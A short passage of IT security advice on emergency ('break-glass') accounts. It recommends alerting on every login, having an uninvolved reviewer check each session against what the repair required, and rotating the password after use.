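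Since nobody uses an emergency account for routine work, any login to it can trigger an immediate alert, as with a decoy account. An intruder might cause an outage to make the login look justified, so after each use, someone who didn't take part in the repair should compare every action in the session with what the repair required. The company should also replace the password after each use.
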